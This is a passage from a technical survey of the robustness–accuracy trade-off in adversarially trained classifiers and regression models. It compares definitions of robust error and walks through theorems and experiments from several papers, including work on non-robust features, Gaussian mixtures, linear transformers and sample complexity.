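Under the usual definition, the constant model has lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier fails at both images because the attacker can change its answer by moving from one image to the other, while the constant model fails only at b.

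0-1 SCORE reverses the order, ranking the Bayes classifier above the constant model. The Bayes classifier is right at every point the attacker can reach. The constant model is wrong at b, which the attacker can reach from either image, so its score is twice its clean error.

The adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues is zero for both models. Moving between a and b changes the reference label, so the definition does not count that move as an attack, and no other attack is available. The two models differ only in clean error, so this risk is useful only when added to the clean error. The adaptive loss penalises the constant model only because it includes the clean error. Over-robustness penalises the constant model at a, where it correctly answers 1 but would still answer 1 if the attacker moved the input to b.

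These scores are all calculated correctly, but each is based on a different rule for which label a model should give b when the attacker started from a.

### Whose label is correct at x′?

There is a good case for keeping the original input's label as the target. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the corrupted-instance definition suits a classifier that sees only a corrupted input and has to recover the label of the uncorrupted one. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, and a fraudulent email is still fraudulent after the sender rewords it, because the attacker changes only how the thing looks. If an attacker swaps a and b, the constant model labels half of the originals correctly, and the Bayes classifier labels none of them correctly. The usual robust error therefore gives the right ranking for someone who needs to know what the original was.

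Pang and colleagues want the truth at x′ instead, and they take it from the data distribution. But the data and a person can disagree about an image if it contains patterns that predict the label and that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard image datasets are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive:

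E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

A feature f is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x′) stays at or above some γ > 0 even when an attacker makes y · f(x′) as small as possible within the perturbation set. A useful feature is non-robust if no such γ exists.

In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. chose a new class for each training picture, at random in one version, and altered the pixels slightly until a standard network assigned the picture to that class. They then relabeled the picture with the new class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabeled, with pictures of cats labeled as trucks, for example. Yet a new network trained on it classified ordinary test pictures with good accuracy, so the slight alterations must have carried information that also predicts the labels of natural images.

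Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and each image has two features. The visible feature indicates the correct animal 95% of the time and the invisible one 99% of the time, and their errors are independent given the animal. The attacker can reverse only the invisible feature. An image that looks like a cat but has the invisible pattern of a dog is a dog with probability 0.84. The Bayes classifier therefore follows the invisible feature whenever the two disagree, and its clean error is 1%.

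An attacker can change this classifier's answer on every image without making a change that people can see. Its usual robust error is 100%, but its 0-1 SCORE is zero, because the correct label according to the data changes along with the answer. SCORE would therefore count the behaviour that first made people worry about adversarial examples as perfect robustness.

Pang and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming label invariance, which fails at every image in the example. People usually believe in label invariance because they can't see the alteration, but SCORE takes its target from the data. Human vision can therefore justify the assumption for SCORE only if, throughout B(x), the most probable label according to the data is also the one people would give.

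The conflict can return if people are the reference instead. Suggala and colleagues note that when g is not a Bayes classifier, minimizing clean error favors the Bayes classifier, while minimizing adversarial risk favors g. If g follows the visible feature in the example, the Bayes classifier's total is 0.01 + 0.941λ, because an attack succeeds wherever the two features agree before the attack. A model that copies g has a total of 0.05 for every λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.04, the best model copies g, and clean accuracy falls from 99% to 95%. More data would not help, because robustness here requires ignoring information that predicts the label.

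Ilyas and colleagues make the best case for letting the data, rather than human perception, determine the correct label. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, and by that standard a tail or an ear is no more natural a feature than an invisible texture that predicts equally well. They call adversarial vulnerability "a human-centric phenomenon". This view is plainly right in some applications. If a biopsy supplies the label for a medical scan, a pattern that no radiologist can see may still be a real sign of disease, and a definition that required the model to ignore it would lead to wrong diagnoses.

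However, the relabeling experiment shows only that invisible features predict the label, not that they add anything to what is visible. It therefore does not show that the data and people disagree about altered photographs. If people labeled the images by looking at them, the visible content determines the label, apart from the labelers' inconsistency, and a person is about as good as a Bayes classifier. This is how Suggala and colleagues defend their choice of reference. The invisible features can still be highly predictive, because in natural images they nearly always agree with the visible ones. An attacker creates images in which the two disagree, and natural data may contain almost no such images. This is the same problem as in Gourdeau and colleagues' two-bit example.

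Later papers also question how much of the phenomenon these features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful outside the supervised setting where Ilyas and colleagues found them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that such bugs could exist. The choice of reference hardly matters for a bug, because nothing in the data supports the model's answer either.

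The best argument for using human judgment to define the correct label is that people can judge images that natural data doesn't cover. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the result to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, natural photographs of one class vary in about ten. The network was confident about a vast number of images that look like noise. Natural data can't directly show that it was wrong, because such images never occur there, but a person can see at once that they don't belong to the chosen class.

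Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower, and that even in the most robust networks it was far from the dimension of natural photographs. They treat the dimension of natural photographs as a measure of human perception, which overstates the gap. A person still recognises a cat after a slight change to any of the image's 3,072 numbers, so the set of images that people call cats also extends in every direction, even if the set of natural photographs doesn't. The comparison does support using human judgement for images that people labelled, because human judgement nearly always matches the data's labels on natural examples and also provides labels for altered ones, where the data may have none.

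## Theorems in which the conflict survives unlimited data

Under label invariance, the Bayes classifier minimises both clean and robust error. A theorem in which the two conflict even with unlimited data must therefore describe data where an attacker can sometimes move an input to a point with a different Bayes label. Several such theorems exist, and they differ in how many inputs an attacker can move this way. That number is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the best robust classifier loses.

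### Labels that alternate at the scale of the attack

The simplest example comes from Zhang and colleagues. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cut this interval into stripes of width ε. All inputs in a stripe have the same label, and the labels alternate between −1 and +1 from one stripe to the next, starting with −1. The attacker may move an input by up to ε.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
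|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier labels every point correctly, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. The classifier that always predicts +1 fails only on the inputs labeled −1. No classifier has a robust error below one half. Pair each x in a −1 stripe with the point x + ε in the next stripe. The attacker can move x to x + ε, so a classifier is robust at x only if it predicts −1 at x + ε, which is wrong there because the label is +1. At least one point of every pair therefore counts as an error.

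The conflict depends entirely on the match between the width of the stripes and ε. If the stripes instead have width w, the Bayes classifier fails on a share 2ε/w of the inputs, ignoring the ends of the interval, while the constant classifier still fails on half. By a similar pairing argument, no classifier beats the Bayes classifier until ε reaches w/4. At that point the attacker can change the Bayes label of half of all inputs, and clean and robust accuracy still do not conflict.

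### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved the best-known theorem of this kind. Their data have two equally likely classes, one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of each other

If p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, then with 10,000 weak features η is 0.03, and each weak feature is almost pure noise. But their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so it predicts the class far better than the strong feature does.

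The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, where ε is at least 2η. In the example 2η is 0.06, far too little to turn a strong feature of +1 into −1. But subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, which is exactly how the weak features of the other class behave. The theorem states that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

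δ · p / (1 − p)

For the proof, let A be a classifier's clean error rate on inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its clean error rate on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. If p is the probability that the strong feature is right, the clean error is pA + (1 − p)B. Attacking an input whose strong feature is right makes it statistically identical to a natural input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives the attacked input its original label only when it would mislabel the natural one, which happens at rate B. Likewise, it is right at rate A on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least one half, each term is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error term containing the same rate, A or B, and the bound follows.

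At p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, which meets the bound exactly. The theorem covers every classifier, however complex, so more data or computing power cannot raise the limit.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a linear classifier trained normally with a support vector machine's loss has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training leads the classifier to ignore the weak features, so its clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

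SCORE depends on how the attack changes the true class probabilities. Given the weak features alone, the log-odds of class +1 are 2η times their sum. With η = 3/√d, the log-odds in favor of the right class average 18 with a standard deviation of 6, whatever the number of features. The strong feature adds or subtracts ln 19, about 2.9. The attack lowers the total by exactly 36, so the log-odds for a typical input go from about 21 in favor of its class to about 15 against it. The Bayes label changes for about 99.4% of inputs.

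Under 0-1 SCORE, the Bayes classifier makes no errors, while the classifier that relies on the strong feature is wrong somewhere in B(x) for about 99% of inputs x. This reversal does not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about recovering the class of the original input.

The theorem requires ε ≥ 2η, but the conflict starts with much weaker attacks. If ε is below η, the attack reduces the mean of each weak feature from η to η − ε, and the best robust classifier is the one that would be best for data with those smaller means. This classifier gives the strong feature relatively more weight. The results for p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d are as follows.

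| Attack size ε | Bayes classifier: clean / robust accuracy (%) | Best robust classifier: clean / robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5η | 99.95 / 97.0 | 99.89 / 97.9 |
| 0.7η | 99.95 / 90.5 | 99.57 / 95.6 |
| η | 99.95 / 66.9 | 95.0 / 95.0 |
| 2η | 99.95 / 0.6 | 95.0 / 95.0 |

The loss in clean accuracy is negligible when the attack size is half of η and reaches five percentage points at η, where the attack makes the weak features worthless. The loss arises because the attack damages some features and leaves the others intact, which changes how much weight a classifier should give to each.

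Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. To check that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not come just from training only on attacked images, they also trained with half of each batch unaltered. At 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. These experiments fit the theorem's mechanism, but they can't show that the remaining loss would persist with unlimited data.

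### Gaussian classes

In bell-curve models, one can write down the best robust classifier and see exactly when it differs from the Bayes classifier. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, consider two classes with means μ and −μ and the same spread in every direction. The class +1 makes up a share π of the data, and the attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance ε smaller than the length of μ. With q = ln((1 − π)/π), the two classifiers are

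Bayes: sign( x·μ − q/2 )

best robust: sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖) x·μ − q/2 )

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the classifiers are identical. Otherwise they differ for every positive ε, and no classifier minimises both errors. The attack weakens the evidence in x but can't change how common each class is, so the class frequencies should get more weight. They play the same role here as the strong feature in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

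Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a mean of length 1, a rare class that makes up 20% of the data, and ε = 0.5. The best robust classifier has a higher clean error than the Bayes classifier (13.7% against 11.2%) but a lower robust error (18.6% against 20.8%). The increase in clean error comes from the rare class. On unaltered inputs, the robust classifier mislabels 65% of that class, compared with 38% for the Bayes classifier.

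In this example, about 16% of inputs lie within ε of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, where the attacker can change the Bayes label. If the classes were equally common, 24% of inputs would lie that close, but the best robust classifier would give up no clean accuracy. The attacker would gain as much from one class as from the other, so moving the boundary would not reduce robust error.

An input counts as a robust error if it lies within ε of the region where the classifier gives the wrong answer, so robust error is the probability of that region enlarged by ε. Among all regions with a given probability under a bell curve, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged (Gaussian isoperimetry). In their proof, Dobriban and colleagues replace each of a classifier's two regions with a half-space of equal probability. They then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about optimal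 statistical tests, to show that the half-spaces leave no gap between them. So for any classifier, there is a linear one whose clean and robust errors are both at least as low. The problem reduces to choosing a threshold along one line, where the attack has the same effect as moving each class mean towards the other by ε.

Making the classes equally common removes the conflict when there are two classes, but not always when there are three. Suppose three equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −2, 0 and 2, and ε is again 0.5. The Bayes classifier puts its boundaries at −1 and 1. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and splits the line at 0 has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier.

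| Classifier | Clean error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 21.2 | 41.1 |
| Never names the middle class | 34.9 | 37.8 |

The middle class has a boundary on each side, so it is robust only in the strip from −0.5 to 0.5, and keeping it also makes the outer classes vulnerable. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best interval classifier either drops the middle class or gives it a region more than 2ε wide, so a slight change in the class proportions can make the best boundaries jump. They conjecture that no other kind of classifier does better, but the conflict doesn't depend on the conjecture, since the Bayes classifier already has the higher robust error. CIFAR-10's classes are also equally common, and this example shows that equal class sizes alone do not rule out a conflict there.

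The attacker's norm also matters. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best linear classifier for two equally common classes shrinks each feature's mean toward zero by ε and ignores features whose means are no larger than ε in size. Its relative weights differ from those of the Bayes classifier unless all the useful features are equally strong. For example, if two features have means of 2 and 1 and ε is 1, the best robust classifier drops the weaker feature, which raises clean error from 1.3% to 2.3% and lowers robust error from 18.6% to 15.9%. Earlier work that Dobriban and colleagues cite showed that no nonlinear classifier has lower robust error when the classes are equally common.

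In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) found a similar dependence on the norm when the number of examples per feature was limited. If a linear classifier could separate the training data with enough margin, adversarial training against a Euclidean attacker left clean accuracy unchanged, but training against an ℓ∞ attacker reduced it.

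### Unequal variances and a transformer

Even with equally common classes and a Euclidean attacker, robustness and accuracy can still conflict if some features are noisier than others. Kumano proved this in October 2026 for transformers that learn a new task from labeled examples given alongside the input to classify, without any change to their parameters.

In Kumano (2026), *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, each task has two equally likely classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. This arrangement is rotated at random, and the transformer must infer the rotation from the examples. The attacker can move the input being classified, but not the examples, by a Euclidean distance of up to ε√d, which must be less than the length of μ. The transformers use a simplified, linear form of attention and have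 enough layers to represent the best classifier.

Let r be the number of different variances among the directions in which the class means differ. The theorem lets both the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task go to infinity. If ε is zero or r is 1, the adversarially trained transformer reaches the lowest possible clean error. If ε is positive and r is at least 2, its clean error stays above that minimum by a fixed amount.

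The reason lies in the weights that the two classifiers give to the features:

Bayes: Σ⁻¹μ

best robust: (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ ≥ 0 solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε√d

In a direction with variance λ, the robust weight is λ/(λ + τ) times the Bayes weight. If all directions have the same variance, every weight shrinks by the same factor and no prediction changes. If the variances differ, the factor is smaller in directions with lower variance, so the robust classifier relies less on features that are precise but easy to push across the decision boundary.

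For example, let one feature have means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and let another have means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The Bayes classifier gives much more weight to the second, less noisy feature and has a clean error of 0.07%. An attacker who can move an input by a distance of 1 raises its error to 77%. The classifier with the lowest robust error has a clean error of 1.2% and a robust error of 13%.

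That robust classifier is the best of all classifiers, not just of linear transformers, so the conflict comes from the data. Kumano credits the formula to earlier papers. Kumano's new contribution is a proof that adversarial training across many tasks leads a deep enough linear transformer to this classifier on tasks it has never seen, and that ordinary training does not, even with unlimited data.

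Kumano also tested transformers with standard attention on two-class image tasks whose classes were absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs, and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The data were limited, so these losses in clean accuracy may have causes other than the one in the theorem.

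### Regression, where the truth moves with every input

When a model predicts a number instead of a class, even the smallest attack creates a conflict. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that y = x·θ₀ plus noise of variance σ₀², where the features in x are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The model predicts x·θ, and the attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Let s² = σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². Apart from a scaling factor, the mean squared errors are

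clean: s²

under attack: s² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · s + ε²‖θ‖²

The prediction error is normally distributed with standard deviation s, so its average size is s√(2/π). The attacker can always add ε‖θ‖ to the size of the error. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the formula for the attack.

The clean error is lowest at θ = θ₀, whereas the error under attack also grows with the length of θ. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every optimal compromise between the two is a scaled-down copy of θ₀. If θ₀ has length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε is 0.5, the model with the lowest error under attack has coefficients 0.52 times as large as the true ones. Its clean error is 1.23, compared with 1.00 for the true coefficients, and its error under attack is 1.76, compared with 2.05. Adversarial training approaches the optimal trade-off curve as the number of examples per parameter grows, so more data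 do not remove the trade-off.

Pang and colleagues' objection to the fixed target applies fully here. The average value of y at an altered input x′ is x′·θ₀, but the attacked model has to match the y of the original input. If the target changed with x′, the true coefficients would have the lowest error both with and without an attack. In classification, a small change in the probabilities can leave the most probable class unchanged, but in regression any change in the average value of y changes the correct prediction.

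In regression too, the target should sometimes stay fixed when the input changes. If a model predicts a house's price from its floor area and the owner misreports the area, the correct price stays the same, so a model that reacts less strongly to the reported area is a sensible compromise.

### How far the decision boundary moves

A theorem from October 2026 is more reassuring about small attacks. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, take two classes, unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, and ask how far the best robust classifier can be from the Bayes classifier. They measure this by the Hausdorff distance. Roughly, one finds the point that one classifier assigns to class 1 and that lies furthest from the other classifier's class-1 region, and takes its distance to that region. Within any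 bounded part of the input space, this distance is

at most C₀√ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners

at most C₁ε if the boundary is suitably smooth

C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on ε. An earlier bound, of order ε^(1/(d+2)), was almost uninformative for images, because the expression is 0.999 at CIFAR-10's usual ε and d = 3,072 pixel values.

The important assumption is that the class densities are continuous and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Any shift of the boundary then reduces clean accuracy, which limits how far a robust classifier can usefully move the boundary.

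A rough calculation gives the two rates. For small ε, robust error is about the clean error plus ε times the amount of data along the boundary, so it can be lowered by making the boundary shorter or moving it through sparser data. Shifting a smooth boundary by a distance s lowers the second term by order εs per unit of boundary and adds clean error of order s². The two effects balance when s is of order ε. Cutting off a corner of size s in d dimensions lowers the second term by about εs^(d−1) and adds clean error of about s^(d+1), so the balance is at s of order √ε. To make this rigorous, Morris and colleagues cut a small ball out of the robust classifier's region and show that this would lower its robust error if the boundary had moved too far.

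However, the distance between the boundaries does not determine the extra clean error. That error is the difference between the class densities, added up over every point where the two classifiers disagree, so it depends on how much data lies between the boundaries and how unevenly the classes share that data. A thin strip that contains nearly all the data can add more error than a stray region far from the boundary that contains almost none.

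For a fixed distribution and a small enough attack, robustness adds little clean error. The classes are almost evenly matched next to the boundary, so mislabeling a strip of width s there adds clean error of order s² at most. If the boundary is smooth, robustness to an attack of size ε therefore adds clean error of order ε². In Dobriban and colleagues' example, where one class has probability 20%, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the extra clean error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.04.

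In the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, a typical input lies only about 0.035 from the Bayes classifier's boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, although each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can push almost any input across the boundary. Moving the boundary by a small distance could therefore relabel most of the data. The bound of δp/(1 − p) holds for every classifier, so a more flexible classifier doesn't help in this model. Morris and colleagues nonetheless describe this result as one about linear classifiers, and present their own result as evidence that more flexible classifiers can be both robust and accurate.

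The theorems do not contradict each other. As ε shrinks, Zhang and colleagues make the stripes narrower and Tsipras and colleagues make the weak features weaker, so in both examples nearly every input stays within ε of the boundary. Morris and colleagues hold the distribution fixed, so fewer and fewer inputs lie within ε of the boundary as ε shrinks.

For photographs, the distribution and ε are fixed, so whether the bound is informative depends on the constant C₁. In the smooth case, C₁ is the number of dimensions times a factor that depends on the densities. For CIFAR-10 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the bound is about 96 times that factor. No two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound rules nothing out unless the factor is below about 0.01.

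## Conflicts caused by limited data and limited model classes

Robustness and accuracy can conflict even when no attack changes the correct label, because there is too little training data or because the family of models contains no classifier that is both robust and accurate. If the true label distribution is constant throughout every B(x), SCORE and the standard robust loss are identical, so redefining the label at x′ cannot remove the conflict.

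### Correct examples that raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding correctly labeled examples to a training set can make a model less accurate, even in linear regression without noise. In the paper's setup, the true output is x·θ*, and there are fewer examples than coefficients, so many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Ordinary training picks the shortest of them. Robust training does the same after adding altered copies of the inputs, each with its correct output.

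Their simplest example has three features and one training input, (0, 0, 1). The true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), so the correct output is 1. The attacker can add or subtract (1, 1, −1), which never changes the true output. One altered copy of the training input is (1, 1, 0), also with output 1. Ordinary training leaves the first two coefficients at zero because the training input is zero in those features. Robust training must also fit the altered copy, so these coefficients must sum to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm sets both to 0.5.

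Suppose the features are independent bell curves with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10. Robust training lowers the mean squared error under attack from 3.6 to 2.75, but it raises the clean error from 1 to 2.75. It moved the first coefficient halfway to its true value and pushed the second, which was already right, off by 0.5. The second error costs ten times as much because that feature varies more. Raghunathan and colleagues trace the damage to this mismatch: the estimator prefers short coefficient vectors, while the clean error depends on how much each feature varies. In general,

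clean error (ordinary) − clean error (robust) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is what the extra examples add to the estimated coefficients, and w is what the estimate still lacks. The first term is never negative. The second can be, and in the example the terms are 2.75 and −4.5. Robust training cannot raise clean error if all features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the examples and their altered copies together determine every coefficient.

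*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* shows the same effect in a curve-fitting problem. The correct function is a staircase, and slightly altering a whole number doesn't change the expected output. Nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where the staircase coincides with a straight line. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds roughly that line and predicts well. Robust training makes the curve flat around each number in the training set, which leaves it badly wrong at numbers missing from the set. With 25,000 examples, the training set has no such gaps, and robust training has the lower clean error. The loss is convex, so poor optimisation can't explain robust training's disadvantage with 40 examples.

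Robust training can also give lower clean error than standard training at every sample size. It did so when the steps of the staircase all had the same height, which makes the robust solution the simplest one. It also had lower clean error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

### Robust self-training

Unlabeled data can largely replace extra labeled data in these examples. Several groups proposed robust self-training in 2019. This method trains an ordinary model on the labeled data, uses that model to label a large set of new inputs, and then trains a second model robustly on both sets.

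Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the conflict in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled inputs. The second model's clean error is never higher than the first model's, and its error under attack equals its clean error. They measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ on natural inputs, so a model's clean error is its squared distance from the truth. Among the models that fit the labeled data and give constant predictions under attack, the second model is the one nearest to the first. These models form a flat set that contains the truth, and moving to the nearest point of a flat set never increases the distance to any point in it. In the three-feature example, the first two coefficients become 10/11 and 1/11, and both errors fall to 0.09.

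On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack at the usual ε.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
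| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training raised clean and robust accuracy by several points without changing the target at x′. But it recovered only about half of the lost clean accuracy, so the theorem's guarantee did not carry over to these networks. The labels assigned to the unlabeled images mattered, since a variant that used those images only to keep predictions stable reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES without the extra images.

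Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the labeled set grew, which suggested to them that it would vanish with unlimited data. That is a long extrapolation from at most 50,000 images. The CIFAR-10 leader still trails ordinary networks in clean accuracy despite training on 300 million synthetic images, although such images are not a full substitute for new photographs.

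### How many examples robustness needs

Robust accuracy can also take more data to learn than clean accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two equally common classes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The classes are normally distributed with means θ and −θ. There are d features, and a typical entry of θ has size 1. If the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4), a learner can reach 99% clean accuracy from a single example by multiplying it by its label, +1 or −1, and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

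Against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε up to ¼, averaging about ε²√d examples in this way gives 99% robust accuracy, and one example is enough if ε is very small. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no algorithm does noticeably better than random guessing under attack.

With 10,000 features with means of ±1, a noise level of 5 and ε = 0.25, a classifier trained on one example has a clean accuracy above 99.9% but a robust accuracy of about one half. With an average of five examples, both are above 99.9%. Each weight learned from one example is mostly noise. On an unaltered input, the errors from thousands of noisy weights largely cancel, but an attacker can push every feature in the direction that makes these errors add up.

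A classifier with the true weights would almost never fail under this attack, so the correct label almost never changes within B(x). The usual robust error and 0-1 SCORE are therefore nearly equal. The lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from examples, including one that minimises an estimate of SCORE.

This result explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why robust training lowers clean accuracy. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied how much robust training raises clean loss compared with ordinary training. They used data from similar bell curves and a linear classifier with a limit on the size of each weight. With their loss, each feature's weight depends on the feature's average over the training data after each example is multiplied by its label. Ordinary training gives every feature the largest allowed weight, with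 the same sign as this average. Robust training does the same, except that it gives zero weight to any feature whose average is smaller than ε in absolute value.

With very few examples, the averages are so noisy that dropping a feature does little harm. With more data, ordinary training learns the right signs while robust training still drops many useful features, so the gap widens. If ε is below the feature's true mean μ, the gap eventually closes because the averages settle above ε, but if ε is above μ, the gap grows with every new example. For one feature with μ = 1, a noise level of 2 and ε = 0.5, the gap peaks at about 14 examples, where it is more than ten times as large as with one example. By 64 examples it has fallen to a fifth of its peak.

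Limited data causes the conflict only when ε is below μ. In the other case, the best robust solution differs from the best ordinary one even with unlimited data, as in the theorems of Tsipras and colleagues. We can also conclude less about accuracy from this result because Chen and colleagues use a loss that is proportional to the size of the weights. Halving every weight makes this loss worse without changing any predicted label.

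Classes that follow bell curves always overlap slightly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) removes the overlap by assuming that some linear classifier has zero robust error. It proves that for any learning algorithm and any number of examples n, there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n, where d is the dimension of the data. On the same distribution, ordinary maximum-margin training has an expected clean error of at most order 1/n. In these hard cases, the classes are barely far enough apart for any linear classifier to withstand the attack, so only one is robust, though many are accurate. Finding the robust one takes examples close to the edge of each class, and the number needed grows with d.

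The disadvantage disappears if the classes stay a distance γ from the decision boundary even after the attack. A simple robust learner then has an expected robust error of order 1/n, with a constant that depends on γ and the spread of the data but not directly on d. This learner is therefore also accurate.

### Classifiers too simple to be robust

More data cannot help if the family of models contains no classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5. Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any attack, so the correct label never changes, and a majority vote after rounding is both accurate and robust.

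Linear classifiers cannot round. The table shows what happens when they give equal weight to a number of features and zero to the rest.

| Features used | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 13 |
| 100,000 | almost 100 | almost 0 |

The trade-off is severe within this family, although the task itself has none. Schmidt and colleagues found that the amount of data needed also depends on the model class. On similar two-valued features, linear classifiers need many examples to become robust, but one example is enough if the features are first rounded. They suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

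Rounding is a simple fix, so Nakkiran built a second example that has no simple fix. The input is a string of bits z plus one faint feature that reveals the label g(z), where g is a function that is extremely hard to compute. An ordinary classifier reads the label from the faint feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute g, which may take exponentially more time. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that g only needs to be too hard for the networks in use.

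Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited model classes explain the trade-off on CIFAR-10, because networks there are flexible enough to fit even the attacked training images perfectly. But *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can fit its training set robustly and still be too small to be robust on new inputs. If the classes are well separated, a network with roughly N·d parameters can robustly classify N training examples of dimension d. Robustness on new inputs may require exponentially many parameters in d, even when a linear classifier has perfect clean accuracy.

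Their construction resembles Nakkiran's second example. It can be pictured as a grid of points on a flat surface, with each point shifted very slightly above the surface if its label is +1 and below it if its label is −1. The labels are arbitrary, but a linear classifier only has to check which side of the surface a point is on. A small attack hides the shift, so a robust classifier has to store the label of nearly every grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. The points are far enough apart that no attack can turn one into another, so every altered input still has a clear correct label.

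For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and classes about 16/255 apart, their lower bound is of order 10^615 parameters. This bound is for the worst distribution they could construct. The labels of real photographs are not arbitrary, and people can recognise altered photographs with a finite brain.

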